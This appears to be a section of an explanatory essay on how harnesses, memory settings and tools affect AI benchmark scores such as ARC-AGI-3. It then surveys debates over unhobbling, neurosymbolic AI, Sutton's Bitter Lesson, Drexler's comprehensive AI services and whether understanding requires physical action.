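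OpenAI objected that the official setup hid what its models could do. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but once this record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in its products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes older material instead of deleting it.

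In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues went much further with a harness called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. The table shows the same model's results on the public games with each setup.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's original harness | 13.3% |
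| Reasoning retained, older material summarized | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

Part of the last result may come from extra attempts, because when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues replayed it with more reasoning and kept the better score.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, if testers report them, but not harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now reports two official results, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own methods for retaining reasoning and summarizing long conversations. Code execution remains off by default, and web search is off because it could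 leak the private games. Specialized harnesses have a separate community leaderboard.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A common interface also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

The choice of harness makes a large difference on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test leading models.

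| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score from November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the model's score on the standard setup.

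A score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, because the formula penalizes every wasted move heavily. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### The model or its builders

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. This is good evidence that the harness mattered, but it doesn't show that the harness worked out how to play.

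The harnesses differ in how much their builders had to know about the games. The program that replays human moves contains complete solutions supplied by people. Schema's designers supplied a strategy, but the model still had to discover the rules of each game. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games. It gives the model access to its own earlier reasoning, much as OpenAI's products do in other work.

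Human players also kept their reasoning from one move to the next, so in that respect the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer than the standard harness does. The retained reasoning also meets Clark and Chalmers's main conditions, because it is always present and the model relies on it directly. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that it lasts only as long as the conversation, so a model could get a perfect score on these games and have no memory of them the next day.

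GPT-6 Astra also did some of what Schema's designers had prescribed on its own, such as writing out each game's rules. When ARC Prize tested it in another harness that let it run code, it built its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats this as a joint result of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or notepad.

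Memory settings alone do not explain the scores. With its reasoning retained and older material summarized, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private games with similar help. The two sets contain different games, and ARC Prize has described the public set both as easier and as harder than the others. But a gap of nearly 60 points suggests that the newer model was much better at working out unfamiliar games. The adapter let the model use an ability that the standard harness partly suppressed.

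In other systems, it is harder to tell how much each component contributes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tests ideas about a game with short series of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes this result to many choices about design, training and running the model rather than to any single component. People designed the system for this contest, so its score reflects their preparation as well as the model's ability to learn.

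Developers can also prepare a model during training, where the preparation is harder to detect. ARC Prize warns that they could train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles. It suspects that this happened with the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, by accident or on purpose, because Gemini 3 used their color codes correctly in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned them. No similar evidence has emerged for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But a ban on specialized harnesses cannot stop a developer from putting the same preparation into a model's weights. Chollet's formula would count that preparation as prior knowledge and lower the result, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the moves.

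## The dispute over whether joining components leads to general intelligence

Nearly everyone agrees that tools make language models more capable. They disagree about why, and therefore about how much joining more components can achieve. Some think the model already has the ability and tools only let it use that ability, while others think tools supply something that neural networks lack. They also disagree about whether models will stop needing what people build around them, whether general intelligence has to be a single system, and whether a system can understand the physical world without learning by acting in it.

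### Removing obstacles from a capable model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls additions such as tools, memory and time to think "unhobbling". In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), an essay from his series *Situational Awareness*, he compares a language model to a person who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Scratch paper would help that person a lot without making them more intelligent.

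Aschenbrenner argued that a trained model has abilities its usual setup keeps it from using, and that fairly cheap changes to the setup release them. He thought the main obstacles left in 2024 were of this kind, since models had no long-term memory, could not use a computer as people do and could not work on one problem for long. He concluded that removing these obstacles, along with continued growth in training computation, would turn chatbots into "drop-in" remote workers and bring AGI by 2027. He defined AGI as a system that could do essentially any job people do remotely, and thought robotics might take longer.

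Part of Aschenbrenner's evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates models. On METR's tasks for agents, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released, which had further training, succeeded 20% of the time, and later training, tools and a harness raised this to nearly 40%. He also cites Davidson and colleagues, who found that many such additions improved performance as much as multiplying the training computation by 5 to 30.

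These figures don't distinguish between bringing out an ability the model already had and adding a new one. Some of METR's improvement came from training, which changes the model itself, and a web browser supplies facts that the model never had. The difference matters for generality because an ability already in the model may be as broad as its training, while one that comes from a tool only helps with tasks the tool is suited to.

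ARC-AGI-3 provides a better example of a harness releasing ability that a model already has. GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply when a harness preserved its earlier reasoning, although the harness contained nothing about the games. At the other extreme, the harness that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for GPT-5.4-mini did nearly all the work itself, so the ability came from Opus 4.7.

Aschenbrenner expected the largest gains to come from models working longer on a task. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of thought, and several million to months. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to use that many tokens productively. Some readers doubted this because the gap between a chatbot and an agent still seemed large to them, and longer inputs had helped less than they expected. Models now use millions of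 tokens on a single task, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of how well they use them.

The forecast has a year left. It would look weakest if models with ample memory, time and full use of a computer still could not hold an ordinary remote job, and only a better base model changed that. Aschenbrenner allowed for something like this when he wrote that unhobbling might stall and leave us with expert chatbots.

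### Adding symbols to a neural network

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, gives the tools much more of the credit. For decades he has argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols such as equations, programs and databases. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, reasons as follows:

1. Neural networks learn well from examples but generalize poorly beyond them. Symbolic systems generalize well but are poor at learning. The equation *y* = 3*x* + 2, for instance, works for every value of *x*, including values that nobody has tried.
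2. A language model that calls a Python interpreter combines the two, so it is neurosymbolic by definition.
3. On many tasks, such combinations do better than neural networks alone.

He concludes that events have vindicated neurosymbolic AI, and that many recent improvements probably come from better use of symbolic tools rather than larger networks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside".

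Marcus points to Apple's puzzle experiments, in which models failed without code, and to a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. The chart shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model's score without tools seemed to level off as training computation grew, while adding tools raised the score sharply.

A strong reply is that the neural network decides what program to write and when to run it. Newer models get more out of the same interpreter because general training made them better at using it. Running code greatly improved the results in Koplow and colleagues' experiment, but only because the models could write a correct program for an unfamiliar problem. Since the gain required both the network and the interpreter, it does not fully support either Marcus or his critics.

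The leveling off on Humanity's Last Exam did not last either. Claude Mythos Preview later did better without tools than several earlier models had with them. Marcus has a possible answer, since he thinks reasoning models borrow search and repeated attempts from symbolic AI, and that many train on data generated by symbolic rules. But this makes "neurosymbolic" a very broad term, especially since he suspects that even GPT-4 had symbolic filters among its safeguards. If nearly every product is neurosymbolic, the label cannot explain why some work better than others.

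Marcus's 2026 restatement, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, has the same difficulty. It argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, owes its quality to being neurosymbolic and not to scaling. As evidence, Marcus cites leaked source code that includes a 3,167-line component written in the style of classical AI, with 486 branch points. The size of this component shows that Anthropic relied on conventional programming, but not how much that programming contributed to Claude Code's quality. To measure that, someone would have to run an older model in the same harness and the current model in a simpler one. Harnesses can matter a great deal, as Li and colleagues found when they ran the same models in several.

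In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus also cites a robot experiment by Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University. He reports that a system with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best vision-language-action model (VLA). On a four-block version that neither kind of system had seen, the system with the planner succeeded 78% of the time and the VLAs never did. It also used far less energy. But the researchers built it for this kind of task, and Marcus accepts that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation requires. A language model that writes its own planner comes closer to doing that.

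Marcus says that "bolting" interpreters onto language models has value but may not lead to general intelligence, though critics sometimes take him to be claiming that a model with an interpreter is nearly there. He thinks neurosymbolic AI is probably necessary but not sufficient, and that general intelligence will also need explicit models of the world and much closer integration. He even doubts that language models should remain at the center. He therefore sees the laboratories' use of harnesses as only a first step in the direction he recommended, but not as a failure.

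The strongest evidence against Marcus's position would be a neural network that generalized as well without symbolic tools as with them. The models of 2026 don't do this on long exact calculations, but they come much closer on unfamiliar games, since GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where code execution is off by default. GPT-6 Astra tends to write out the games' rules in logical form, which suggests that symbols may be as useful as Marcus says, but also that a network can learn to produce and use them without anyone building them in.

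### Structure that models outgrow

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would expect that. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from a pattern he sees in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from a general method that uses more computation, which keeps getting cheaper.

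In 1997, a chess program that searched enormous numbers of moves beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation. He concludes that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

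Scientific American quotes him as saying that the lesson still applies and that adding a symbolic, more handcrafted element is "probably a mistake".

Sutton and Marcus largely agree about what worked in computer Go but classify it differently. Sutton treats it as a victory for search and learning. Marcus counts AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as neurosymbolic, because search is a classical symbolic technique. Their main disagreement is over how much people should build into a system by hand.

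Whether a tool is the kind of structure Sutton warns against depends on what it contains. A Python interpreter is closer to a general method by his criteria. It contains the rules of a programming language but nothing about the task, and it lets a system turn more computation into better results, as FunSearch did. A robot function for grasping an object and putting it down is hand-built structure, and so is a harness with a strategy for one benchmark. A store of text is harder to classify. It contains what people have discovered, but so does the text that language models train on.

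Recent results with specialized harnesses fit the prediction well. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did about as well without Schema as GPT-5.6 Sol had with it, though on different games. On ARC-AGI-2, single models caught up with elaborate search systems, and Gideoni and colleagues found that simpler search methods often matched evolutionary ones.

Benjamin Spiegel, a computer scientist at Brown University, objects in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that people often read too much into Sutton's essay. He points out that human insight into structure produced some of the most successful neural networks. Convolutional networks, for example, assume that an object looks the same wherever it is in an image, and the transformer's attention mechanism assumes that distant words can be related. Sutton himself accepts convolution as one of the few ideas that modern computer vision still builds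 in. His lesson therefore leaves open how specific an assumption can be before it hinders a system.

A component with built-in knowledge of a task would count against Sutton's argument only if it kept its advantage, at equal cost, through several generations of models. The kitchen robot's milk log would not count, because no amount of computation can reveal when someone opened a carton. A harness written by experts could count, but the evidence so far suggests that such harnesses lose their advantage as models improve. In Qian and colleagues' study, harnesses that always helped a weak model often held back a stronger one.

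### Many services and no single general agent

In the arguments so far, the model is the center of the system. Eric Drexler questions whether the system needs a center. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he starts by observing that organizations do things no individual can, because their members specialize. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants, engineers and people who deal with customers, and each group can learn and do most of its work without knowing much about the others'.

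Drexler argues that AI systems gain from specialization for the same reasons. He adds that AI can increasingly take over the task of developing new AI systems. A collection of AI services that includes building new ones could therefore extend its range indefinitely. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services" and holds that it would amount to general intelligence without any single general agent.

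He also suggests that software could choose a service from such a collection by representing tasks and services as vectors and sending each request to the nearest service, much as a text store finds the passage closest to a question. If someone asked the kitchen robot to fold a tablecloth and no existing service was close enough, the request would go to a slower service that trains a new folding policy. Later requests of that kind would go straight to the new policy. If training failed, a still slower service would do the research needed to find a better method.

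Some of Drexler's predictions have come true. He expected neural networks to use conventional software for jobs such as symbolic mathematics, through interfaces at least as good as the ones people use, and language models now do this through tool calls. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. According to Clark, Drexler now writes about AI as an ecology of systems and about the institutions needed to direct it.

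Drexler had imagined separate systems for separate services and did not foresee how much one model could do. In 2023 he acknowledged that a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this weakened his case that a single general system would be too complex, though he did not think it decisive. Some critics go further and say that AI has been moving toward large unified systems ever since he made that case.

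Robotics gives some support to both sides. Gemini Robotics 2 divides the work between a planner and a vision-language-action model (VLA), as Drexler would expect, but GPT-6 Astra often did as well as specialized policies without using a VLA. A collection of excellent services is also not generally intelligent if it can't determine when to rely on each one, and coordinating components can reduce performance, as it did on familiar tasks when general-purpose models supervised MolmoAct.

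Drexler could reply that large models specialize internally. He describes a translation network in which thousands of small "expert" networks came to handle different aspects of language without anyone assigning them. But if a single model also counts as a collection of services, his claim becomes very hard to test. The strongest evidence against the stronger version of his claim, which predicts separate systems, would be one model that outperformed the best coordinated systems at everything from mathematics to fast robot control, and at lower cost. No model has done this, since general-purpose models still control robots much more slowly than policies trained for that task.

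### PaLM-E and the hope of a single network

In 2023, Google's PaLM-E model raised hopes that combining different kinds of data in one network would lead to general intelligence. It took in camera images and other sensor data along with text, wrote plans for robots to carry out, and later became one of the starting models for RT-2. DeepMind's earlier model, Gato, had also handled many kinds of task with one network, but there was little sign that learning one task helped it with another.

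PaLM-E did show such transfer. With only 320 examples for each of two planning tasks, one version more than doubled its performance when it also trained on data from other robots and on general images and text. Training on images and text alone was not enough, since PaLI, a leading vision-language model with no robot data, failed on questions about which objects were on the left of a table or on top of one another.

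Some early readers thought the transfer was very important. One wrote that AGI already existed but human-level machine intelligence did not, because models still had poor memory and limited ability in robotics. Another thought that multimodal learning and memory might together be enough for AGI, and moved a forecast of human-level coding from about 2026 to about 2025. But separate policies did most of the physical work in PaLM-E, so its results are better evidence about planning than about physical skill.

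### Whether understanding requires action

Spiegel argues that this whole approach is a mistake. His case against what he calls "patchwork AGI" has four premises:

1. A general intelligence must be able to solve physical problems, such as untying a knot, repairing a car or preparing food.
2. Symbols cannot fully represent these problems. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way.
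3. A model that learns to predict the next token keeps whatever helps it predict, which may be a set of shortcuts and not a model of the world.
4. Joining language to vision and movement does not solve this, because training each part for its own purpose gives the parts inconsistent ways of representing the same thing.

He concludes that joining modalities will not produce human-level AGI in the near term. He would prefer a system that learns by interacting with its surroundings. It would use one process to perceive text, images and video, and another to write, handle objects and move around.

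Spiegel illustrates the problem of shortcuts with a network trained on Othello moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, which suggested that it had a model of the game. But it had also learned rules that do not always hold, such as that square B4 is empty if nobody played there before a move at A4.

The most direct reply to Spiegel is that his floor-sweeping example counts against a model restricted to text. A robot with a camera and a broom can look at the floor after each stroke. His conclusion about joined systems therefore depends mainly on the claim that separately trained parts cannot form consistent concepts.

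Several robot results support that claim. The *VLM4VLA* experiments suggest that a web-trained vision encoder has to change before it can guide movement well. GPT-6 Astra was better at understanding tasks than at carrying them out. GEN-1 became a capable policy without starting from a web-trained model.

Other results are evidence against Spiegel's view. RT-2 used the same network for text and movement, and it benefited from web pretraining. GPT-6 Astra succeeded without a robot policy, which is hard to explain if a general-purpose model's concepts are useless for action. It also invented its own shorthand for games it had never seen, although Spiegel says that training on human text teaches models to copy human concepts instead of forming their own.

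Robot data does not prevent shortcuts either. π0.5 was trained on a great many demonstrations, yet it almost always failed LIBERO-PRO's tests with changed instructions. Spiegel can answer that demonstrations are recordings of what someone else did, whereas a robot that learns by acting can try something, see it fail and change its behavior. GEN-1 does not settle whether learning by acting prevents shortcuts, because much of its data came from people wearing recording devices.

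A fair test would compare two robots given the same amount of data and computation, one starting from a web-trained model and the other learning mainly from its own actions. Both would attempt unfamiliar physical problems, such as untying new knots, along with ordinary tasks to check that neither was badly trained. Spiegel's position would be hardest to defend if the web-trained robot could untie the knots as reliably as a person after a few hours of practice. If the other robot did better both at the knots and at following instructions about objects it had never seen, those who favor joining web-trained parts would have to explain why knowledge from the web had helped so little.
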